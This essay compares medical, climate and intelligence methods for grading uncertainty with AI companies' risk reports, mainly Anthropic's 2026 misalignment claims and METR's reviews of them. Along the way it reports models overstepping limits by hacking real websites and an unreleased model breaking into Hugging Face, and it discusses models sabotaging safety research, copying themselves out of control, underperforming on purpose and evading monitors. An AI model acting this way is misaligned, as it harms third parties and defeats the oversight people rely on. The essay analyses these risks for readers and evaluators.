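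AI benchmarks have a similar weakness. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In Zhang (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems where a comparison was possible. Yet in the Active Site laboratory trial, access to o3 and similar models made no clear difference to who finished.

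If quizzes tend to exaggerate how much a model helps, a low score should be fairly reassuring, because a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to help much in the lab. GRADE's users reason similarly when they consider the direction of bias. But this reasoning holds only if the testers brought out the model's full ability and the model didn't underperform on purpose.

The trial and the quiz both give very low certainty about weapons. The trial is clearly better evidence, but GRADE has no level below very low, so it can't separate them. A reader who sees only the final grades would think the company had nothing to gain from paying for a trial. Only the reasons for each grade show that a larger trial with current models would fix most of the trial's problems, while a longer quiz would do little to fix the quiz's.

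### What carries over to AI

Indirectness is probably the most useful of the five reasons, because most evidence about AI risks is indirect. A reader can find most of the gaps between a test and a claim by asking who the users were, which model they had, what the comparison was and what the testers measured.

Considering whether results have gone unpublished is useful too. Guyatt and colleagues advise considering a lower rating when all the available studies are small and industry paid for most of them, even if nobody has found an unpublished study. Many AI safety findings come from the company that sells the model, and that company chooses which tests to publish. The company could reduce suspicion by registering its tests in advance, as Active Site did, and then reporting all of them.

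GRADE also allows some evidence without a control group to reach high certainty. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000. People seldom get one otherwise, so no control group is needed to show that colonoscopy caused the injuries. Some evidence that a model is dangerous doesn't need a control group either. When OpenAI's unreleased model broke into Hugging Face's systems, that was enough to show that it could, but no single incident can show that a model is safe.

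### Where the method fails

GRADE's users usually combine several trials, but AI safety has very few. Unlike a drug, which stays the same for decades, an AI model may be out of date before anyone can repeat the first trial. The Active Site trial took a summer to run and another six months to publish, and OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before the trial finished. Medicine has a similar problem with glucose monitors for people with diabetes, which improve so quickly that guideline writers must either ignore studies of old devices or include them at a lower certainty.

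Attackers also adapt to published findings. Viruses evolve, but not in response to what researchers publish. If a company publishes a trial showing that its filter stops 99 per cent of attempts, people who want to get past it will look for whatever worked in the other 1 per cent and share it. The estimate could be right when it is published and wrong a month later, partly because the company published it. None of GRADE's five reasons for rating evidence down was designed for this. Indirectness comes closest, since later attackers are a different population from the ones in the trial.

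No trial could measure whether AI makes very rare disasters more likely, because it would need too many people and would have to let the disasters happen in order to count them. Suppose that one person in a million would cause a catastrophe without AI, and two in a million with it. By the same calculation that gave 320 people for the Active Site tasks, a trial would need more than 23 million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

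Researchers can therefore test only the steps that might lead to a catastrophe, and somebody has to judge how much each step matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes an attempt to do this. Forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. This estimate is useful, but it rests on the forecasters' judgement, which GRADE gives no way to rate.

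## How does the IPCC express uncertainty, and does its language suit company risk reports?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a United Nations body that reviews research on climate change. Its authors cannot rely on randomised trials of the whole planet, so they combine measurements, physical theory and computer models to make expert judgements, and state how sure they are.

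The IPCC drew up its rules for expressing uncertainty at a meeting in California in July 2010. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales, one for confidence and one for likelihood. The sixth assessment, finished in 2023, still used them, and the seventh is now under way.

### Two scales

IPCC authors first assess the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence for a finding, according to *Consistent Treatment of Uncertainties in the IPCC*, a summary from the Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT). They call the evidence limited, medium or robust, and rate agreement among studies and experts as low, medium or high. From these two ratings they choose one of five levels of confidence in the finding: very low, low, medium, high or very high. There is no formula for this choice, but more evidence and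 more agreement should normally bring more confidence.

Confidence on this scale isn't a probability. It was in the IPCC's 2007 report, where "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being right, so it was hard to tell apart from likelihood. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), one goal of the new rules was to distinguish the scales better.

On the likelihood scale, each term covers a fixed range of probability.

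| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | More than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything that is very likely is also likely. Authors are not supposed to use "about as likely as not" when they simply don't know. The friend who says one half for a match between two teams she has never heard of would be breaking this rule. (Many readers don't interpret the words as the table defines them, which is a separate problem.)

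### When authors may state a likelihood

What the authors may write depends on how much they know:

- If they understand a process poorly or can't measure it, they describe only the evidence and the agreement.
- If they know the direction of a change, or its rough size, they give a level of confidence where they can.
- If they can give a range for a change, they add a likelihood where possible, and otherwise only a level of confidence.
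- If they can work out a probability for an event, they give a likelihood, and their confidence should then be high or very high.

In the last case, they needn't print the confidence level. In an IPCC report, "very likely" on its own therefore normally means that the probability is at least 90 per cent and that the authors have good evidence for it.

The IPCC doesn't always keep to this. Its 2013 report called 1983–2012 "likely the warmest 30-year period of the last 1400 years (medium confidence)" in the Northern Hemisphere. The IPCC wanted to give a probability although the evidence from before thermometers was only fair, and it stated the lower confidence so that readers wouldn't assume it was high. The statement illustrates why *Treatment of uncertainties in the IPCC* (Jebeile and Drouet, 2014) describes combining different kinds of uncertainty as difficult.

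Two other pieces of advice in the guidance note matter for company reports. If one finding depends on another, authors should consider rating the cause and the effect separately. They should also write a "traceable account", a passage in the full report that explains how they got from the evidence to the rating.

### Tracing one sentence

In 2013, the IPCC concluded that it was "extremely likely" that human activities had caused more than half of the warming between 1951 and 2010. In the summary, the reference {10.3} follows this sentence and points to the third section of chapter 10. The IPCC explains, in a passage reproduced on the website GreenFacts, that references in curly brackets show which chapter sections support a statement.

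That section compares the observed warming with the patterns that models predict for different causes. A brighter sun would warm both the lower and upper atmosphere, while greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the upper. The world warmed by about 0.65°C over the period. Human activity likely contributed between 0.6 and 0.8°C, and the sun and volcanoes between −0.1 and 0.1°C. Half of the observed warming is about 0.33°C, well below the bottom of the human range.

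If the uncertainty about the human contribution follows a bell curve, the chance that the contribution was below 0.33°C is less than 1 in 1,000. The IPCC put the probability that it was above that level at only 95 per cent, which leaves room for mistakes that all the models might share. A sceptic can dispute the width of the range or the size of the allowance for shared mistakes, and can look up the studies behind both.

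Because each term has a fixed meaning, readers can also follow how a judgement changes over time. For similar conclusions about the cause of recent warming, the IPCC wrote "likely" in 2001, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. The minimum probability rose from 66 to 90 to 95 per cent.

### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. Its first part concerns misalignment. Roughly, a model is misaligned when something in its processing that could affect its output is unethical, illegal or contrary to the rules Anthropic has written for it. Anthropic considers eight ways misalignment could lead to a catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company's control.

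Anthropic argues that the risk is low in eight claims.

| | Subject of the claim | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong covert capabilities, meaning they can deliberately evade the company's oversight | "Unlikely" |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | "Low" |
| 3 | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment, which would appear in a wide range of situations | "Very unlikely" |
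| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in situations narrow enough for tests to miss | "Low", with less confidence than Claim 3 |
| 5 | Mitigation of catastrophic harm from the kinds in Claims 2 and 4 | "Likely" |
| 6 | Mitigation of catastrophic harm from the kind in Claim 3 | "Somewhat likely" |
| 7 | The company's list of dangers | "Sufficient" |
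| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody creates on purpose | "Low" |

This structure is better than what most companies offer. A reader who doubts Claim 3 can read the four arguments for it and the arguments beneath those. Claim 4 also separates confidence from the level of harm, as the IPCC would.

The report's wording is less exact than its structure. It defines terms such as "pervasive" and "severe", but Mowshowitz, who went through the definitions, doesn't think it strictly defines "very low", "low" and "medium" risk. He calls the final rating "kind of vibey". The IPCC's scale doesn't include "somewhat likely" or "somewhat unlikely", so readers can't use it to assign probabilities to those terms.

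### Four arguments for "very unlikely"

Each of the four arguments for Claim 3 supports a weaker conclusion than the claim itself:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "unlikely".
- Experiments in which Anthropic deliberately trained models to misbehave suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".
- The particular training of these models is "somewhat unlikely" to have produced it.
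- Anthropic's assessment of the models' behaviour makes it "unlikely".

Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they are independent. Suppose a reader starts at 50 per cent and considers four arguments, two rated "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". An "unlikely" argument alone would bring her down to 20 per cent, and a "somewhat unlikely" one to 35 per cent. If all four are independent, together they bring her to about 2 per cent. If they all depend on the same assumption, together they may be no stronger than the strongest one, which leaves her at 20 per cent. On the IPCC's scale, 2 per cent is "very unlikely", while 20 per cent is only "unlikely".

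Anthropic's arguments seem to overlap, because several assume that serious misalignment would have become visible by now. That assumption holds only if the models can't hide misalignment, which is Claim 1. The evidence for Claim 1 is that models did badly in tests of hiding their reasoning and actions. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise such tests. Anthropic accepts that it may have underestimated these capabilities, and that many of its other claims would fail if it had.

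Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem. In one of its evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. This weakens any argument that "we would have seen it", though it doesn't show that the models were hiding anything.

### What the words could add up to

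Anthropic divides the risk into three kinds of misalignment (known, unknown pervasive, and unknown context-dependent). The risk from each is a product:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

The total is the sum of the three products. For simplicity, suppose the only harm is a single catastrophe. Two readers put their own numbers on Anthropic's words. All the numbers here are invented.

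| | Anthropic's word | Relaxed reader | Wary reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that known misalignment would cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it | "Low" | 0.1% | 2% |
| The same for unknown context-dependent misalignment | "Low" | 0.1% | 2% |
| Chance of stopping either of these | "Likely" | 95% | 70% |
| Chance that unknown pervasive misalignment exists | "Very unlikely" | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that it would cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it | None given | 20% | 20% |
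| Chance of stopping it | "Somewhat likely" | 75% | 55% |
| Total risk | | 0.06% | 2.1% |

The relaxed reader's total is 2 × (0.001 × 0.05) + (0.01 × 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.0006, or about 1 in 1,700. The wary reader's total is 2 × (0.02 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.45) = 0.021, or about 1 in 48, which is 35 times as high. Yet both readers kept to the ordinary meanings of the words, and both would say they had accepted everything Anthropic wrote.

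They also had to make up one number, because none of the eight claims includes a word rating how much harm pervasive misalignment would do.

These totals assume that Claim 1 is true. Suppose the relaxed reader's total of 0.06 per cent is right if models lack strong covert capabilities, but the risk is 5 per cent if they have them. If "unlikely" means a 5 per cent chance that they have them, the total rises to 0.3 per cent. If it means 30 per cent, which the IPCC's definition also allows, the total is 1.5 per cent, and the word "unlikely" then affects the total more than all the other words in her column.

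The factors aren't independent either. Mowshowitz rejects Claim 6 because pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about has, by definition, escaped detection, so Anthropic is unlikely to have done anything about it. This seems right, since the chance of stopping the harm has to be estimated assuming the company's tests have already failed, and 75 per cent looks high on that assumption. The IPCC's advice to rate causes and effects separately would help here, because authors would have to judge how well their defences work once the unlikely event has happened.

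### From "very low" to "low"

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic still thought its arguments probably supported "very low", but it chose "low" in what it called "an abundance of caution" because it had become more uncertain.

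In the IPCC's terms, Anthropic reported a fall in confidence as a change in likelihood. An IPCC author might instead have kept "very low" and lowered the confidence from high to medium. But arithmetic supports Anthropic's approach, because lower confidence in an argument does mean higher risk when a mistake in the reasoning could hide a much greater danger. Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 if Anthropic's argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it isn't. If the argument has a 99 per cent chance of being sound, the overall risk is about 1 in 5,000. If incidents elsewhere reduce that chance to 90 per cent, the overall risk rises to about 1 in 900, even though the argument itself hasn't changed.

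It would still help to publish both. A reader who sees only "low" can't tell whether Anthropic found its models more dangerous or trusted its own tests less, and the two call for different remedies. Anthropic did make this distinction elsewhere in the report, where it wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability.

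Mowshowitz gives a simpler reason why the rating had to change. Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately created misalignment as "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so it must be at least "low" too. If the ratings had been numbers, somebody would probably have caught this in the first draft. He is inclined to call the risk "medium".

Anthropic's risk label can stay the same while the risk rises. In its April report on the model Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Someone who compared only the labels would have seen no change in April and a jump in August, even though the risk may have been climbing steadily. The comparison with the first Risk Report, from February, is also loose because Anthropic then called this part of the report "Sabotage" and defined the danger somewhat differently.

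Anthropic also revised its rating of the biological risk its models posed in February, from "very low" to "low", because it discovered that its contractors had been using Claude without the biological-weapons filters at the time. Constantin reports that the discovery made Anthropic think it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. That is a reason for lower confidence in the whole report, including the parts unrelated to biology.

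### How much METR's agreement adds

Under the IPCC's rules, confidence depends partly on whether experts agree. The closest thing to a second opinion on the misalignment claims is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October. Mowshowitz (2026), in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes the review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

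Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its conclusions followed from the evidence it described, but not whether that description was accurate or complete. Agreement between two people who read the same document adds less credibility to a finding than agreement between two climate scientists who analysed different measurements. It mostly shows that the document is persuasive, though trained sceptics are harder to persuade than most people.

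Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes in response to its comments but didn't alter any conclusion. So the review is probably what METR wanted to publish. But because of the veto, the public might never have seen the review if METR had concluded that the risk was high. METR had arranged the work before Anthropic announced its new terms for outside evaluators, and expected different terms in future.

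METR has reviewed Anthropic's work more thoroughly. For its March review (METR, 2026), METR had an unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, along with other material. It found the evidence generally clear but disputed the strength of some of the reasoning, and it disagreed with Anthropic about how well the company's alignment assessment would catch a problem. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version. This is much closer to the IPCC's process, in which reviewers comment on a draft and the authors then have to improve it.

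METR also had fuller access for its November review of the part on automated research, and the right to disclose whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic had redacted. In that review, it questioned whether Anthropic's models were still below an early-warning threshold. This suggests that a reviewer's agreement shouldn't count for much when its access was limited, though one case can't show that better access leads to more disagreement.

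In a review included in the August report, Claude also raised the concern that the models might have learned to do well in the alignment assessment in particular. Anthropic had largely dismissed this concern. The criticism is useful, and Mowshowitz shares it. But a favourable review from Claude would have added very little to the agreement, because Anthropic trained Claude and the models it reviewed are from the same family.

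The public opinions on the misalignment part show perhaps medium agreement. METR accepts the conclusion more readily than the method. Mowshowitz thinks near-term catastrophic harm is clearly unlikely, but he came away less reassured than before because he had expected stronger arguments.

### Public science and private evidence

The part of the IPCC's 2013 report that contains the sentence on human causes of warming had 209 lead authors, cited more than 9,200 publications and drew 54,677 review comments. Governments approve the summary line by line, and some have an interest in the findings because they sell oil, but no government employs all the authors or controls the literature. Anthropic writes its Risk Report about its own models, using evidence that is partly unpublished, and chooses who else may see that evidence.

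"Agreement" therefore means something different inside a company. Ten Anthropic researchers who reach the same view have read the same test results, share an employer and hold a stake in its success. The IPCC's guidance warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become too confident in it. The risk is greater when the group can't easily hear from outsiders.

Publishing the evidence also makes mistakes easier to find. In its 2007 report, the IPCC wrote that the chance of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high". Calibrated wording hadn't prevented the mistake, but outsiders exposed it by following the reference to a campaign group's report, and from there to a magazine article based on an interview. The IPCC withdrew the claim in January 2010, and the embarrassment helped bring about the independent review whose recommendations the guidance note addresses. Nobody outside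 Anthropic could have found the missing filters that made its February rating wrong, because nothing in the published report led to them.

The references in the August report tend to lead to evidence that is hard for outsiders to check. Mowshowitz finds that the support for Claim 4 is mostly that Anthropic's experience suggests it, and that an outsider can hardly evaluate two of the four arguments for Claim 3. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a company monitors its models could help a misaligned model evade the monitoring. A company that withholds such details could at least state where the public evidence stops and whether an outside reviewer has seen the rest.

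The IPCC's likelihood scale is too coarse at the low end for company risk reports. Its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from zero to 1 per cent. That is fine for most questions about the climate, but it doesn't distinguish a 1 in 200 chance of a catastrophe from a 1 in a billion chance. "Very unlikely" is broader still and could describe a 9 per cent chance. Companies would need bands that go much lower, perhaps each covering a factor of ten, like those in the workbook of Wisakanto and colleagues.

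The IPCC's rule that a likelihood needs high confidence doesn't transfer well to company risk reports. Applied strictly, it would remove most of the likelihoods from Anthropic's report and leave statements such as "medium evidence, medium agreement". A company that has to decide this month whether to go on using a model needs some estimate of the probability, however poor the evidence, whereas the IPCC can leave a question open until its next assessment. The IPCC's 2013 sentence about the warmest 30 years is a better precedent, because it gives a likelihood with only medium confidence.

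Claim 3 might then read: "We put the chance of unknown severe pervasive misalignment at 1 to 10 per cent (medium confidence; the evidence is in section 2.9, and outside reviewers have seen half of it)." The figures are invented, and Anthropic might well choose lower ones. With a claim in this form, METR could dispute the range and the confidence level separately, and a reader could check next year whether either had changed.

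## How do intelligence agencies grade judgements and sources, and does that suit claims by an interested party?

IPCC authors mostly weigh published studies that anyone can look up, whereas intelligence analysts often have to rely on people who want something in return and whose stories no outsider can check. A reader of an AI company's risk report is in much the same position as those analysts, since the company knows far more than she does and has a stake in what she concludes.

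### Seven bands of probability

US analysts follow the directive ICD 203. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued it in 2007 and last approved it in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* sets out seven probability bands, each with its own wording. British agencies use a similar scale called the probability yardstick.

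| US term | Probability | UK term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

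The British bands have gaps between them. The gaps make neighbouring terms easier to tell apart, but an analyst who puts the chance at 7 per cent has no term for it.

The same phrase can stand for different probabilities on different scales. Anthropic rated one kind of hidden misalignment "very unlikely", which a climate scientist would read as at most 10 per cent and a US intelligence analyst as 5 to 20 per cent. A company that uses such phrases should say which scale it means.

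Like the IPCC's scale, both are too coarse for rare disasters. The American scale has no term for anything below 1 per cent.

### Two sentences instead of one

ICD 203 also requires analysts to explain how confident they are in the basis for a judgement. That confidence depends on the logic, the sources and how well they understand the subject, and US estimates usually rate it high, moderate or low. It is meant to rest on these factors rather than on how sure the analyst feels. Saylor Academy's teaching text *Looking at the Fine Print* warns that people can grow more confident while their chance of being right stays about the same.

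Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Suppose one writes, "We have low confidence that an attack is likely." Some readers will conclude that an attack is unlikely, when the analyst meant that it is likely but the evidence is poor. Under ICD 203 she would write:

> An attack is likely. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one source whom we have never met.

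IPCC authors sometimes add their confidence in brackets after the likelihood instead of stating it in a separate sentence. This is shorter, but a separate sentence has room for the reason for that confidence, which is often what the reader needs most.

### The Admiralty code

ICD 203 directs analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including a source's access, motives and possible bias. Under the much older Admiralty code, an analyst grades the source with a letter and the item of information with a number. British naval intelligence developed the code around the start of the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it.

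| Source | | Item | |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The analyst should choose the letter, which grades the source's reliability, separately from the number, which grades the information's credibility. If you are sitting in your office and a friend who has never misled you phones to say it has burned down, her report is A5. A stranger's report that it's raining is F1 if you can see the rain yourself.

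### Iraq, October 2002

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. They wrote that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" and listed this among their high-confidence judgements. After the invasion in 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles of either.

The agencies also wrote that Iraq had mobile facilities for making biological weapons. Nearly all of the evidence came from an Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. German officials questioned him and passed on his reports, but refused to let the Americans interview him. A few other sources seemed to support him. US military intelligence had judged one of them a fabricator five months before the agencies made the claim, but nobody withdrew his report. In 2011, Curveball admitted that he had made up his story.

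Curveball should have had an F for reliability, because the analysts couldn't question him or check his record. His reports were detailed and fitted what they already believed, so they could easily have made the mistake of giving the information a 2. But even with "F2" beside the sentence about mobile facilities, a reader would have seen that the agencies didn't know whether to trust him.

The CIA released an even firmer public version that month, which left out many of the "we judge" phrases and several disagreements between agencies. The Senate's intelligence committee later criticised the paper for presenting judgements as facts.

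The estimate used confidence levels without explaining them, according to the US government's National Intelligence University (NIU). NIU reports that the estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require checks on whether agencies expressed their uncertainty properly, and ICD 203 followed.

### What is wrong with the code

The Admiralty code would not have prevented the mistake by itself. Analysts judge an item partly by whether it agrees with other information, so a false report that fits a false belief gets a good credibility rating. A rating of "confirmed by other sources" adds little support if those sources got the story from the same place.

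The letter also combines honesty, competence and access. A company could report its tests truthfully but be bad at testing, and a reader who saw only a C wouldn't know whether to worry about lies or mistakes. A good record on unimportant matters also doesn't show that a source will be honest when the truth would harm its interests.

F and 6 mean only that the analyst doesn't know, although they look like the worst grades. A stranger, graded F, may be more trustworthy than a known liar, graded E. The code also has no rule for combining the two grades, so analysts can disagree about whether B3 is better than C2.

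In practice, people don't assign the two grades independently. A 1968 US Army study found that most ratings were matching pairs such as B2 and C3. If analysts let their opinion of the source decide the number, the number adds almost no information.

### A survey of sixteen colleagues

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report rated the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research as "very low". The rating covered Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable models. Most of Anthropic's tests of independent work had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains how the survey worked.

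The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1 per cent and someone who put it at 49 per cent would both have ticked it, so even a unanimous result would have been compatible with a substantial risk.

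The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, the level of protections that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the table containing the question mentioned abilities "that we don't expect to see". Both could have encouraged reassuring answers. METR also doubted that employees could judge AI's effect on their work. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower.

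Five of the 16 initially gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that "None of the participants believed" the model met the threshold. METR (2026) pointed out in its original review, published in May, that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had tried to show that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research, but progress could speed up dramatically without full automation. For example, AI could write all the code and run and analyse every experiment, while people only chose the direction of the research.

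METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that on that evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. But METR agreed that the risk was very low, because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of science.

METR rated each of Anthropic's main claims separately for the rigour of its analysis, the adequacy of its information and METR's own agreement with it. METR marked "agree" for the claim of very low risk, although it recorded "significant issues" with the rigour of the analysis.

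### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR also read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

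If the estimate was more likely too high than too low, Anthropic must have put the chance of a factor of 2 or more below one half. "Plausible" suggests that the chance wasn't tiny either. The American term "unlikely", meaning 20 to 45 per cent, seems about right. Anthropic could have written:

> It is unlikely that AI has doubled the speed of our research. We have low confidence in this judgement because our best tests no longer register improvements.

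The second sentence would have mattered because, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, Anthropic kept its rating for this risk at "low" but with noticeably less conviction.

As with the CIA's paper on Iraq, the public version was firmer than the one for insiders. But Anthropic showed METR both versions, and METR published the difference within three months. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that the factor was 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

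### Recasting the judgements

In its November review, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. Neither METR nor Anthropic uses the scales below, so these ratings are only rough translations of their words.

| Judgement | Likelihood | Confidence | Source and item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February: catastrophe from automated research | Almost no chance, or lower | Low, on the evidence in its report | C3 |
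| METR, May: the same | Almost no chance, or lower | Moderate, mostly from other evidence | B2 |
| Anthropic, August: AI has doubled the speed of its research | Unlikely | Low | C3 |
| METR, November: catastrophe from the July models | Almost no chance, or lower | Moderate | B2 |
| METR, November: those models had crossed the threshold | Roughly even chance | Low to moderate | B3 |

Anthropic gets a C here because two of its public summaries were more reassuring than the evidence behind them. Its raw test results would deserve a better grade, and it gave METR the information that revealed both problems. METR gets a B because it has published its reasoning and criticised a company whose cooperation it needs. Another reader could reasonably give either one a different grade.

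The "roughly even chance" is a guess at what METR meant by "plausible", which could also mean a 25 per cent chance. METR could settle this by choosing a probability band.

The table shows that METR agreed with Anthropic on the likelihood for Opus 4.6 but thought the evidence in the report was weak. Someone who read only the conclusions would think that METR had endorsed Anthropic's case. Months of harmless public use are reassuring about Opus 4.6, but an unreleased model has no such record. If Anthropic gave its staff the same survey about an unreleased model and again reported a very low risk, readers would have much less reason to believe it.

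The two November judgements are consistent because the threshold is an early warning. A company can reach it while a catastrophe remains very improbable.

Confidence also depends on who is judging. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published with the November review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. Brinsa explains that the main public evidence, an index combining many benchmarks, gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about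 equally well.

METR's staff could also draw on the redacted evidence, though they found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A reader with only the public numbers has to trust the staff to have weighed the rest properly, so METR's letter grade matters more to her than to anyone at METR.

On 6 November, Ajeya Cotra went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), arguing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, and was giving a personal opinion. Anthropic had told investors that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it announced that it had met it, relying on its expectations. These statements don't confirm each other in the Admiralty sense, because Cotra relied on METR's report, and METR and Anthropic both relied largely on Anthropic's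 data.

Readers should also ask which answer would suit the company in each document. Slow progress is reassuring in a risk report, while fast progress may attract investors in a share prospectus, although the company can also get into legal trouble for hiding a risk from them. Anthropic was an interested party in both cases, but its interests differed.

### Who can rate the company?

A reader can give a company a letter grade for reliability only if somebody has compared its past statements with the facts, which usually takes inside access. METR's access has varied a lot. For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts. For the May review, it had a private supplement and could question Anthropic's staff, but it saw only summaries of the conversations with the five employees.

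From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had access to much more information, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. Anthropic could still refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and was not given the chance, so Anthropic's records remained its main source.

Anthropic's control over publication has changed too. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's May review, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing. METR said it wanted to avoid such a veto in future. For the November assessment, METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions and could disclose whether redactions affected its findings. The public therefore learned that important evidence was missing, but couldn't examine it.

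Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the information could accelerate other AI developers. This is a sensible safety reason, but the redactions also protect the company's business. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

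Money can compromise a reviewer as well. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR discloses that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models and credits for using them. A reviewer that needs a company's permission to do its next study has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, even if the company never pays it. METR's reviews suggest that this hasn't stopped it from criticising Anthropic, though readers can't see any criticisms it decided not to make.

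Anthropic's other evaluators include the consultancy Accenture, which formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help Accenture's clients use Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial reason to want Claude to look safe.

Anthropic also chooses who evaluates it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but hadn't when the report came out, as Mowshowitz noted. A reviewer who answered to the trust would at least not have been hired by the managers who wrote the report, though the trust itself isn't an outsider.

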